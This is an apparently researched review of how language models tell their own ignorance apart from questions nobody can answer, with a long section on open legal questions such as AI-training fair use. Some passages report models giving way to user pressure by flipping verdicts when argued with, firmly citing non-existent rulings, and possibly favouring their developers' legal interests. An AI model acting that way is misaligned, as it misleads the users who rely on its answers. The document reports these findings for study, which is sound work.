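*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses a single model and calculates how strongly the probability of an answer would respond to small changes in the model's parameters. A strong response suggests that training did not determine the answer, so the paper counts it as epistemic uncertainty. It combines this measure with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to predict whether answers are correct. The combination scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions.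 On TriviaQA, which tests plain recall, it did little better than guessing. A model's own ignorance ought to be easiest to find in plain recall, so the method is not yet much use for telling that ignorance from everyone's.

Tomov and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, which measured how much a model's answers varied, read its internal activity, or compared three different models. On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, the methods scored 0.65 to 0.91 at ranking questions by the model's true epistemic uncertainty. On a set of questions with several valid answers, the scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.65. The comparison of three models, which is closest to the textbook formula, fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5.

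The standard in this test is strict, however. To get a true distribution for "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the team counted how often Wikipedia mentions each name in that role, which gave 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that always says Elsa is badly wrong by this standard, even if it has learned both names. Some of the collapse may come from this choice of standard.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used a simpler standard and still found a decline. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. Any acceptable answer counted as correct, and the correct response to the third question was to ask for the missing detail.

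They tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, and measured how well each method's scores identified the replies to reject. A perfect method scores 1 and random rejection scores 0. On single-answer questions, the methods averaged between 0.45 and 0.64. With all three question types mixed, as in ordinary use, the best method scored 0.43. Asking a model to state its confidence was among the better methods on single-answer questions, at 0.61, but scored only 0.26 when several answers were acceptable.

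Goloburda and colleagues attribute uncertainty to the model's limited knowledge whenever a question is well specified and presupposes one correct answer. An unsolved conjecture meets both conditions, so their scheme would wrongly attribute the uncertainty to the model and have it look up an answer that nobody has written down.

The vocabulary makes results hard to compare. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic error as a wrong answer given with more than 50% confidence, and an aleatoric error as one given with 50% or less. After they trained a model to state its confidence more accurately, the epistemic share of its errors fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. The model's stated confidence had really improved, but the questions it got wrong had not become any more random.

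### A larger model in place of the truth

The true distribution is rarely available for ordinary text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model's predictions instead. If a small model spreads its probability over many possible next words and a much larger one puts most of its probability on one, the small model probably lacks available information. The word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly certain to anyone who knows the lake. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so the larger model will also spread its probability over many words.

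The experiment used Meta's early LLaMA models, a small one with 7 billion parameters and a large one with 30 or 65 billion. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training ended, so neither model could have memorised it. The team selected places where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, which is equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely words. They labelled a place epistemic if the large model's entropy there was close to zero, and "aleatoric-like" if it was also between 2 and 3 bits.

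They then trained a linear probe on the small model to predict the label without access to the large model. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes text, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe reached an AUC of 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter model and 0.93 with the 65-billion-parameter one. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random epistemic place above a random aleatoric-like one, so guessing gives 0.5. The small model's entropy alone gave 0.54. The small model's internal activity therefore contained information about what could be known that was not apparent from its stated probabilities.

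A probe trained on Wikipedia also worked on other material, with an AUC of 0.88 on question-and-answer forums and about 0.8 on computer code. This makes it less likely that the probe had only learned quirks of encyclopedia prose. Results were weaker for Pythia, another model family, where the linear probe scored 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

The headline figures are also higher because the team left out the places where the large model was only moderately sure. When they put these back, accuracy for the 65-billion pairing fell from about 85% to about 75%. A working assistant would meet such cases all the time.

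Their other test needs no large model once it is running. It relies on how readily a model copies a hint:

1. Take the text so far and let the small model propose several next words.
2. For each proposal, write out the text with that word added, then a marker that starts a new document, then the original text again.
3. See how sure the model now is of the next word, and keep the lowest entropy across the proposals.

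A model that lacks a fact should adopt the one in the hint, whereas a model with a free choice among answers should still give weight to several. A small model trained on artificial data behaved this way, copying the hint for questions whose answer never changed and ignoring it for questions whose answer was redrawn at random each time. On real text the test gave AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA, against 0.52 to 0.56 from entropy alone, and it failed on Pythia. Ahdritz and colleagues did not try it on open questions. A model might well adopt a hint that some court has upheld the business owner's privilege, since a new document could report such a ruling. The test would then class her question as knowable.

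### When the larger model is unsure too

High confidence from the larger model is fairly good evidence that an answer exists, although the model may have memorised a passage or be wrong. Its uncertainty is much weaker evidence that a question is open. Ahdritz and colleagues describe their aleatoric-like group as a catch-all. It includes places where many words would fit, places where both models lack the same information, and mixtures of the two.

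To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the questions that stump a small model are open, and that the larger model is unsure about all of them and about 30% of the settled ones. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would be unsure about 50 open ones and 285 settled ones, so only 15% of the questions it was unsure about would be open. If a better model were unsure about just 3% of the settled questions, that share would rise to about 64%. The inference is therefore more reliable with stronger models, and today's best models know far more than LLaMA did.

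But making a model larger doesn't add information that is missing from its training data. Models in one family usually learn from the same text, so they all lack rulings issued after their shared training cutoff and decisions that exist only in a paid legal database. All of them may therefore be unsure about a question that a court has settled.

The method also judges whether the next word is knowable, which is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. After "The number of planets in the universe is", a well-trained model may give "unknown" a probability close to 1. The entropy is then close to zero, and the method would class the next word as knowable. In a sense that is right, because it is known that nobody has the number. Any measure that takes low entropy as a sign that the model has the answer will miss cases where the model is confident that the question is open.

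### UA-Bench

Another approach is to have the model name the source of its uncertainty. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* tests this with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. For each question, a model must reason step by step and then either answer or choose a label, "model uncertain" for its own limits or "data uncertain" for a question with no single answer.

The answerable questions are hard by design. Some require combining facts from several sources without a search tool, and others come from mathematical olympiads. The unanswerable ones are SelfAware questions and school or competition maths problems with a condition removed. A question counts as model uncertain for a particular model when it has an answer and the model fails to give it, so the label isn't assigned in advance.

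Each kind of uncertainty has its own F1 score. For model uncertainty, recall is the share of the questions a model fails that it labels "model uncertain." Precision is recall divided by the sum of recall and the share of unanswerable questions that the model wrongly gives the same label. If a model uses the label on 40% of its failures and on 10% of the unanswerable questions, its precision is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53, or 53 on the scale of 100 used here. The score for data uncertainty works the same way, with the two labels and the two sets of questions swapped.

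The benchmark covers 18 models, and these results show the range:

| Model | Knowledge: data uncertain | Knowledge: model uncertain | Reasoning: data uncertain | Reasoning: model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
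| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising unanswerable questions and only 29.0 for recognising its own limits. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* takes such differences to mean that models can spot a flawed question but struggle to admit ignorance. The 29.0 is low, but it combines two failures, because a model loses recall both when it wrongly calls the question unanswerable and when it gives a wrong answer.

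The 72.0 is only about five points above what a model would score by labelling every question data uncertain. That model would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Most of the data-uncertain scores on knowledge questions are within about ten points of that. A model that never answered and chose between the two labels at random would average 50, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 50.5. Yet it answered 32.3% of the answerable knowledge questions correctly, the best of the 18 models, so it knew a good deal but was poor at explaining its failures.

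Qwen3-235B's score for recognising its own limits on maths was 84.8 for the version that answers directly and 0.0 for the version that reasons at length first. The two versions were trained separately, so they differ in more than whether thinking is switched on. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.9% to 80.0%. The thinking version still failed on a fifth of the problems, but it attributed practically none of those failures to its own limits. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* suggests that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to expect a solution and, when it can't find one, to attribute the failure to the problem.

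Results from the other Qwen3 models partly support this. The thinking version had the lower model-uncertain score on maths at all five sizes, but the higher score on knowledge questions at three of the five. GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before answering, had the best maths score in the test. Long reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily destroy this ability.

Examples of individual errors show that models made mistakes in both directions. One problem omitted how much chocolate a worker makes per hour, and models introduced variables for the amount, then blamed their own inability to work them out. Another question was about a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The answer is in the page's edit history, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. An assistant that makes this second error will tell people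 that a question can't be answered when they could look up the answer.

UA-Bench can't show whether a model recognises open questions, because neither of its labels means "nobody knows". A model that followed the instructions closely would label "Are we alone in the universe?" as "model uncertain", since the question is clearly worded. It would lose points for this sensible reading because the answer key marks all the SelfAware questions as "data uncertain".

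This could affect a good part of the results. About a quarter of the SelfAware questions that Yin and colleagues sorted lacked a scientific consensus. If UA-Bench has a similar mix, roughly a quarter of its unanswerable knowledge questions are open ones grouped with the vague ones. In a related case, a model was asked "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" It answered that it lacked access to the relevant studies and chose "model uncertain", which counted as an error. But researchers do ask deaf people about their inner speech, so the model's reason was defensible. Reinforcement learning later taught a model to give the answer in the key, and any training on these labels would teach a model to treat unanswered questions as badly worded ones.

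### Newer probes and tests

Kamiński and colleagues ran the newest search for an internal signal of "nobody knows". They trained probes on six recent open models, using three kinds of unanswerable question: maths problems with a missing quantity, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions from SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions that nobody can answer. If a model represents all three kinds in the same way, a probe trained on one should work on the others.

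Probes did carry over between datasets of the same kind, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.97 for maths and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. A probe trained on SelfAware was almost perfect on SelfAware, but scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets. The probe may have picked up differences in wording rather than a separate signal for things nobody knows. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and are worded differently, and a simple classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.94 on the set.

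The team then removed from the models' activity everything that word counts could predict. A signal for the unknowable questions remained, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but in three of the six models the SelfAware probe now also worked to some extent on maths. Kamiński and colleagues call the matter unresolved, which seems right.

Even a clear result would not have identified a signal for "nobody knows" as opposed to "I don't know". The answerable questions in those sets were ordinary factual ones, and the study did not separate out those the models couldn't answer. A researcher looking for that signal would have to compare open questions with settled questions that the model gets wrong.

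Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested only settled questions. They had three open models answer 4,000 factual questions six times each, and located the internal difference between questions a model answered correctly at least once and questions it never answered correctly. Shifting the models' activity towards the "unknown" side raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where a model's answers had varied, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it had repeated in at least four of five further attempts. The intervention works mainly when a model's answers already vary, so an assistant that had firmly learned a non-existent ruling would mostly go on citing it.

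New benchmarks make a similar division. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions about things that a model can't be expected to know, such as events after its training cutoff, obscure facts and invented people or places. Fourteen models scored from 0.31 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines restraint, avoidance of false claims and calibration. Şenol and colleagues distinguish their questions from SelfAware's, which they describe as unanswerable by anyone. A good score therefore shows that a model holds back when it lacks an answer, but not whether it would tell the user to look elsewhere or that there is no answer to find.

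Recent models can still fail at the simpler task of declining to answer. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 94.6% of the answerable questions on a medical test. But it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the right choice. Of those questions, 100 concerned an organ that does not exist. Nobody had warned the model that some questions might be unanswerable, and such a warning had earlier raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to around 50%. The low rate may therefore reflect how models treat exams more than what they can detect. Like AbstentionBench, the test also doesn't distinguish what the model doesn't know from what nobody knows.

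Researchers do have sets made up entirely of open questions. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, but it scores systems on whether they make progress towards a solution and gives no credit for reporting that a problem is open. Zyskind's mixture of studied and open questions is still the closest thing to the missing comparison, though the models had search results to work from.

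## Open questions of law and regulation

Courts and agencies publish most of their decisions, so an assistant can often check whether anyone has answered a legal question. If it finds no clear answer, it still has to work out why, because a question can be open for several reasons, and the asker's position depends on which one applies.

Sometimes no court has decided the point, as with the business owner who wants to put her lawyer's advice into an AI tool. She can argue from the rulings on consumer accounts, but no judge has to extend them to her contract.

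In other cases, courts have decided the point and disagreed. US appeals courts in different regions, called circuits, can read the same federal statute differently. Each reading binds the trial courts in its own circuit until the Supreme Court or Congress resolves the disagreement. If an assistant says only that "the courts are split", that is true, but it leaves out the answer that applies, at least for now, to someone whose case belongs in a circuit that has ruled.

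A ruling generally stays in force while it is under appeal. Trial judges in the Third Circuit had to follow the decision against Ross Intelligence while Ross was asking for a rehearing. Anyone planning around such a ruling also needs to know about the appeal, because the ruling may be overturned.

A legislature can also pass a statute without saying how it applies to a particular case. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, quotes a passage from the EU's AI Act that classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges interpret the law, but exempts those used for "purely ancillary administrative activities" such as anonymising decisions. A tool that summarises case files for a judge could arguably fall into either category. Until a regulator or court decides which applies, a court official buying such a tool has little guidance beyond the text.

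When a legal text doesn't define a word, judges often look for its ordinary meaning. In an insurance dispute, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. He also asked about "toboggan", which can mean a sled, a sharp decline or, in some regions, a stocking cap, and ChatGPT gave only the sled. A confident definition can hide an ambiguity that a court has to resolve.

A proposed rule shows what an agency is considering, but doesn't yet bind anyone. US agencies normally publish a draft, take comments from the public, and then adopt, change or drop it. An assistant that presents the draft as law invents an obligation. If the assistant doesn't mention the draft, a company may have no warning of what it will have to do next year.

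Two regulators can also claim authority over the same asset. In March 2023 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the crypto exchange Binance and called BUSD, a digital token worth one dollar, a commodity. That June the Securities and Exchange Commission also sued, alleging that Binance had sold BUSD as a security. Neither agency could overrule the other. In 2024 a judge dismissed the claim that BUSD was a security, but until then anyone dealing in the token had reason to plan for both sets of rules.

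### Hart, Dworkin and "nobody knows"

The phrase "nobody knows" suggests that an answer exists. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and his American critic Ronald Dworkin disagreed about whether an undecided legal point has one.

Hart argues most fully in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the general words in rules have a core of clear meaning and an uncertain edge. In his best-known example, a rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly keeps out cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it keeps out roller skates. In Hart's view, that question has no answer until a judge rules on it. The judge must choose, guided by things like the rule's purpose, and that choice creates new law.

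Dworkin replied that judges still have law to apply when no rule settles a case, because the law includes principles as well as rules. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case about a young man who had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the court was enforcing law that already existed. He argued that the right answer in a hard case is the one that fits past decisions and best justifies them morally, so one party is entitled to win before the judge says so. He also thought it unfair to hold the loser to a rule that a judge had made after the event.

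An obvious objection is that nobody can prove which answer is right. Two of the judges in *Riggs* dissented. Dworkin responded that people can disagree about a question that has an answer. That is true, but it gives an assistant no way to find the answer. Hart later accepted that law includes principles, but denied that they always point to a single result.

On Hart's view, "nobody knows whether you would lose the privilege" is misleading, because the only unknown is what a future judge will decide. On Dworkin's view, the sentence may be accurate. "Not yet decided" is also accurate on that view, but it could wrongly suggest that a judge is free to go either way, so an assistant should add which answer existing law best supports. "No court has decided this yet" is true on both views and seems the safer wording for legal questions.

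A ruling usually applies to what people did before it, as it did to Heppner's chats with Claude. An assistant should therefore avoid implying that something is allowed for now just because its legality is undecided.

### Matching each claim to an authority

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose checking a legal answer one claim at a time. They write W(c, a, k) for the relation between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the type of user. A claim has legal warrant if the authority

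- exists,
- supports the claim,
- applies in that context,
- is current on that date, and
- has the legal status that the answer gives it, such as binding or merely persuasive.

Only consequential claims need this check, meaning those whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does, such as when she files or whether she hires a lawyer.

The authority a can also be a recorded absence of authority, which matters for open questions. "No court has ruled on privilege under a business AI contract" is itself a consequential claim, supported by a search that found nothing. Taranukhin and Shwartz don't say how thorough that search has to be.

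Annotators give each combination of claim, authority and context one of seven support labels:

| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the user's facts meet its conditions |
| Inferential support | The source supports the claim through a definition, cross-reference or exception |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim |
| Contradiction | The source shows that the claim is false |
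| No address | The source covers the topic but is silent on the claim |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply because of its place, date, court or status |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or no controlling source resolves the claim |

Suppose an assistant tells the business owner that she would lose her privilege and cites *Heppner*. The case is real and on topic, so a simple citation check would pass it. But it concerned a consumer account, so the label should be "no address". That label applies to a single source, and calling the point "unsettled" requires a judgement about all the relevant sources. An assistant that has found three sources that don't address the point can't yet call it unsettled, because a fourth might decide it.

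The label "unsettled" also covers both questions on which courts conflict and questions that no court has decided. A useful record would separate them, because when courts conflict, the answer may depend on where the asker sues, whereas when no court has ruled, she has no ruling to rely on wherever she sues.

Taranukhin and Shwartz score the response separately, by comparing what it does with what it should have done. For an open question, the response should probably narrow the claim, warn the user and abstain from a verdict. It gets no credit on this score if it presents an unsupported high-risk claim, such as a filing deadline, as settled law, and only limited credit if it refuses entirely when the assistant could have supported a narrower answer.

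They also weight errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error = total weight of the unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims ÷ total weight of all the claims

Suppose an answer contains two accurate background claims with a weight of 1 each and an invented deadline with a weight of 5. Only one claim in three is wrong, but the weighted error is 5/7, or 71%. (The weights are invented. In a real test, the designers and legal reviewers would set them in advance.)

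Taranukhin and Shwartz tried this scheme on 18 answers they wrote to six prompts. For each prompt, one answer stated a default rule and cited a real source, one was a broad refusal, and one gave only what the law supported. They then split the answers into 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All 18 answers passed the checks that the source existed and was on topic, but only seven were adequate by the published labels. These were the six that gave only what the law supported and one default answer, which happened to be right because the opponent in that prompt was a private company.

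The other five default answers failed on warrant. One used a real citation to support a false claim, treating *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current test for abortion restrictions although the Supreme Court had overruled it. But the same team wrote the prompts, the answers and the labels, so it isn't surprising that the labels separated the answers neatly. The pilot also barely tests the "unsettled" label, because none of the six prompts is about a point that no court has decided. The closest is about a bankruptcy deadline, and its answer depends partly on the circuit.

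Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that annotators should record lawyers' disagreements about unsettled law, and that a model should get credit for identifying them. This is their reply to the possible objection that lawyers disagree too much to label unsettled law reliably. Their approach seems right, but it makes the work laborious, and they estimate that a benchmark of 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

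### How models decide hard cases

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested how consistently AI models say who should win a legal dispute, using 500 US federal appeals decisions in which at least one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each decision into five paragraphs, with the names changed, that gave the relevant facts and the strongest arguments for each side. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should prevail. Each model got each question 20 times in identical words, with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

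Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed, and for many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions, only one or a few did. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments.

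Using this instability to detect open questions would miss most of them. Judges had disagreed on all 500 questions, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on almost 90% of them. The models also tended to give inconsistent answers on different questions, and only 24 questions were unstable for all three.

GPT-4o agreed with the court's majority 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that the first two did slightly better than chance and the third did worse. Their margin of error of about one percentage point treats each model's 10,000 answers as independent, but these were repeated answers to 500 questions. Using the 500 questions as the sample gives a margin of about four points, so none of the three is clearly different from chance. The disputes were hard enough to divide the judges, and a model that sides with the dissent hasn't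 necessarily made a mistake.

These models date from 2024. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer ones and asked how much the answer depends on who argues the case. They used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty judge set-ups, which differed in model or amount of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument per side and named a winner.

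Each advocate argued for both sides of every case. If only the merits mattered, any advocate would win about half the time. The measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are their wins against each other and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that it made no difference who argued, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

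Every judge was persuadable. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge, averaged over all pairs of advocates. Where the gap between two advocates was widest, the stronger one won 63% of the time with the least affected judge and over 90% with the most affected. For the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), the range was 66% to 79%.

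Judges should be open to good arguments, so these figures don't show that the models judged badly. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100 of 180 cases, so there is no firm standard for how a judge should have reacted. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did. But the models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate put it last, so the models were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't value.

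A verdict that changes with the order of the arguments is harder to defend, because the order has no legal significance. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The 11% figure, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be little more than ordinary variation, because the model departed from its usual answer 8% to 11% of the time even without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget departed from its usual answer only 3% of the time, but the reversal changed its verdict in 18% of trials.

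Another result is more relevant to assistants, which normally receive arguments from only one side. Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the opposite result in 11% or 18% of trials, depending on its reasoning budget. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier answer, as in a conversation, the figures rose to 55% and 66%. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its answer less often when the prompt included its earlier one. A business owner who argues with her assistant about privilege might therefore persuade some models to agree with her, even though no court has issued a new ruling.

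With only 15 cases, the exact percentages could easily change. Both studies made the models pick a winner, so neither shows whether they would otherwise have called the matter unsettled. The questions were also unusually tidy. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that an expert has already removed the clutter from the questions in legal benchmarks, whereas people without lawyers bury or omit the facts that matter. At least one side has no lawyer in roughly three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts, and answers to questions from people without lawyers may well be less stable.

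### How tax lawyers grade open points

US tax lawyers have terms for how likely a position is to hold up on an unresolved question, because their clients have to file tax returns whether or not a court has ruled. In a formal tax opinion, they use these terms to state how likely a court would be to uphold the client's position if the Internal Revenue Service challenged it. Each term usually comes with a percentage, but only some of the percentages have ever appeared in regulations.

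| Level of opinion | Usual percentage | Source of the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 90–95% | Convention |
| Should | 70–75% | Convention |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Treasury regulations |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Convention |
| Realistic possibility of success | About one in three | Earlier Treasury regulations, since replaced |
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | Convention |

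Under the regulations, a position has substantial authority if the authorities supporting it are substantial relative to those against it. This standard falls between "reasonable basis" and "more likely than not". The regulations describe reasonable basis as significantly higher than "not frivolous". Lawyers added the figures of 40% for substantial authority and 20% for reasonable basis, and firms differ over the exact numbers.

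A taxpayer who substantially understates her tax generally owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. Substantial authority for her position normally protects her from the penalty. If she has only a reasonable basis, she has to disclose the position on her return to avoid it, and disclosure makes a challenge more likely. Stricter rules apply to tax shelters.

Several features of the rules for tax opinions would suit an assistant. Opposite positions on the same item can both have substantial authority, so a lawyer can describe an open question without saying which side is right. A lawyer estimating a position's chance of success must assume that the government will challenge it, so the rarity of audits can't raise the estimate. An assistant should likewise keep the chance of losing in court separate from the chance that anyone sues. Under the regulations, a lawyer's opinion is not itself an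 authority, and only the statutes, rulings and other official materials behind it count. Proposed regulations also count, although they don't bind taxpayers.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Few of these positions reach a court, so a firm can't easily find out whether 70% of its "should" opinions would have won. The client also pays for the opinion and usually hopes for a high grade. An assistant that used these words would need to explain them, since few people outside tax law would guess that "should" is about 20 percentage points weaker than "will".

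### Is training AI on copyrighted works fair use?

The question of whether a US developer may train AI on copyrighted works without a licence is open in several ways. To decide whether copying is fair use, judges must consider four factors listed in the copyright statute: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. The statute doesn't say how to weigh them, so courts decide case by case. Even a Supreme Court ruling might not answer the question for every kind of training.

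The question is also underspecified. "Training AI" could mean building a search tool or a chatbot, from works that the developer bought or from pirated copies. These are the main cases as of December 5, 2026:

| Case | Court and date | Result | Effect on other courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Federal trial court in Delaware, February 2025 | Training a legal search tool was not fair use | None directly |
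| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal trial court in California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not | None binding |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal trial court in California, June 2025 | Meta won on the evidence before the judge | None binding |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Third Circuit, September 2026 | Upheld the ruling against Ross | Binds federal trial courts in that circuit |
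| *In re OpenAI* | Federal trial court in New York | Awaiting a ruling as of early November 2026 | None yet |

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the trial court, issued the first ruling. He held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The ABA Journal reported that he had changed his mind about the case, which shows that even a single judge can reach different conclusions from the same facts on a point like this.

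The two California judges both ruled for the developer on training, but for different reasons. In *Bartz*, William Alsup separated training from the way Anthropic had acquired some of the books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes. In *Kadrey*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and he said that such training would often be illegal. An assistant that cited both rulings as support for the view that training is generally fair use would misreport *Kadrey*.

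Anthropic then settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement ended the case without an appeals court reviewing Alsup's reasoning, so the legal question stayed open.

The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on September 29, but its reasoning was still under seal, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). At first, outsiders knew only who had won. By October 2, Authors Alliance was criticising the judges in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) for holding that the headnotes were copyrightable at all. Ross told the full court that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.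 The full court declined to review the case on December 2, so only the Supreme Court can now reverse the ruling.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product. Mills reads the decision more broadly, as denying fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging, which would threaten many chatbot developers. Madigan also thinks these developers have reason to worry (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026), but he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders.

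The New York case could test this. News organisations and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and both sides have asked outside supporters for help or received it. Briefs from the Copyright Alliance (2026) and from the law professor Matthew Sag, Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, show where they disagree:

- The Copyright Alliance argues that developers can already buy training licences, so unlicensed training costs rights holders money. Sag replies that licensing on the scale of the internet is impossible, and that owners have no right to control the market for a use that transforms their work. Counting the lost fee as harm also risks circularity, because a developer owes the fee only if the use isn't fair.
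- Authors also fear that AI-written books will flood the market and reduce their sales, even if no AI book copies theirs. Lawyers call this market dilution. Chhabria took the theory seriously in *Kadrey*, whereas Sag calls such harms speculative and says that individual copyrights are a poor fit for them.
- The Copyright Alliance wants the knowing use of pirated copies to weigh heavily against fair use. Sag would consider it only as part of the effect on the market.

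The federal government has not settled the matter either. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Justice Department later told the New York judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. The judge can consider both views but doesn't have to follow either. He had not ruled as of November 2, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

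The right answer depends on who asks. An assistant can give a fairly confident no to a Philadelphia start-up that wants to copy a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. If a New York company wants to train a chatbot on books it has bought, the assistant should say that the question is open there. It can add that two California judges ruled for developers on narrower grounds than the headlines suggest, and that the Third Circuit's ruling may or may not carry over.

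The assistant's developer may also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have all been defendants in these cases, and a broad ruling against fair use could cost any of them a great deal. Corbo discusses the worry that companies in litigation might shape training data to favour their own reading of the law, and suggests comparing answers from several models. That would help if only one developer had an interest, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude all come from companies that have argued for fair use, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Neither Blair-Stanek and Van Durme nor Suttle and Lillis tested whether models favour their makers. An assistant that answers this question should at least tell the user that its developer is a party to the dispute, and cite rulings the user can read.

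## Open questions of science and medicine

Questions about nature are usually settled gradually, so an assistant that could only reply "known" or "nobody knows" would misreport many of them. Several scientific bodies have written scales for stating how settled a finding is.

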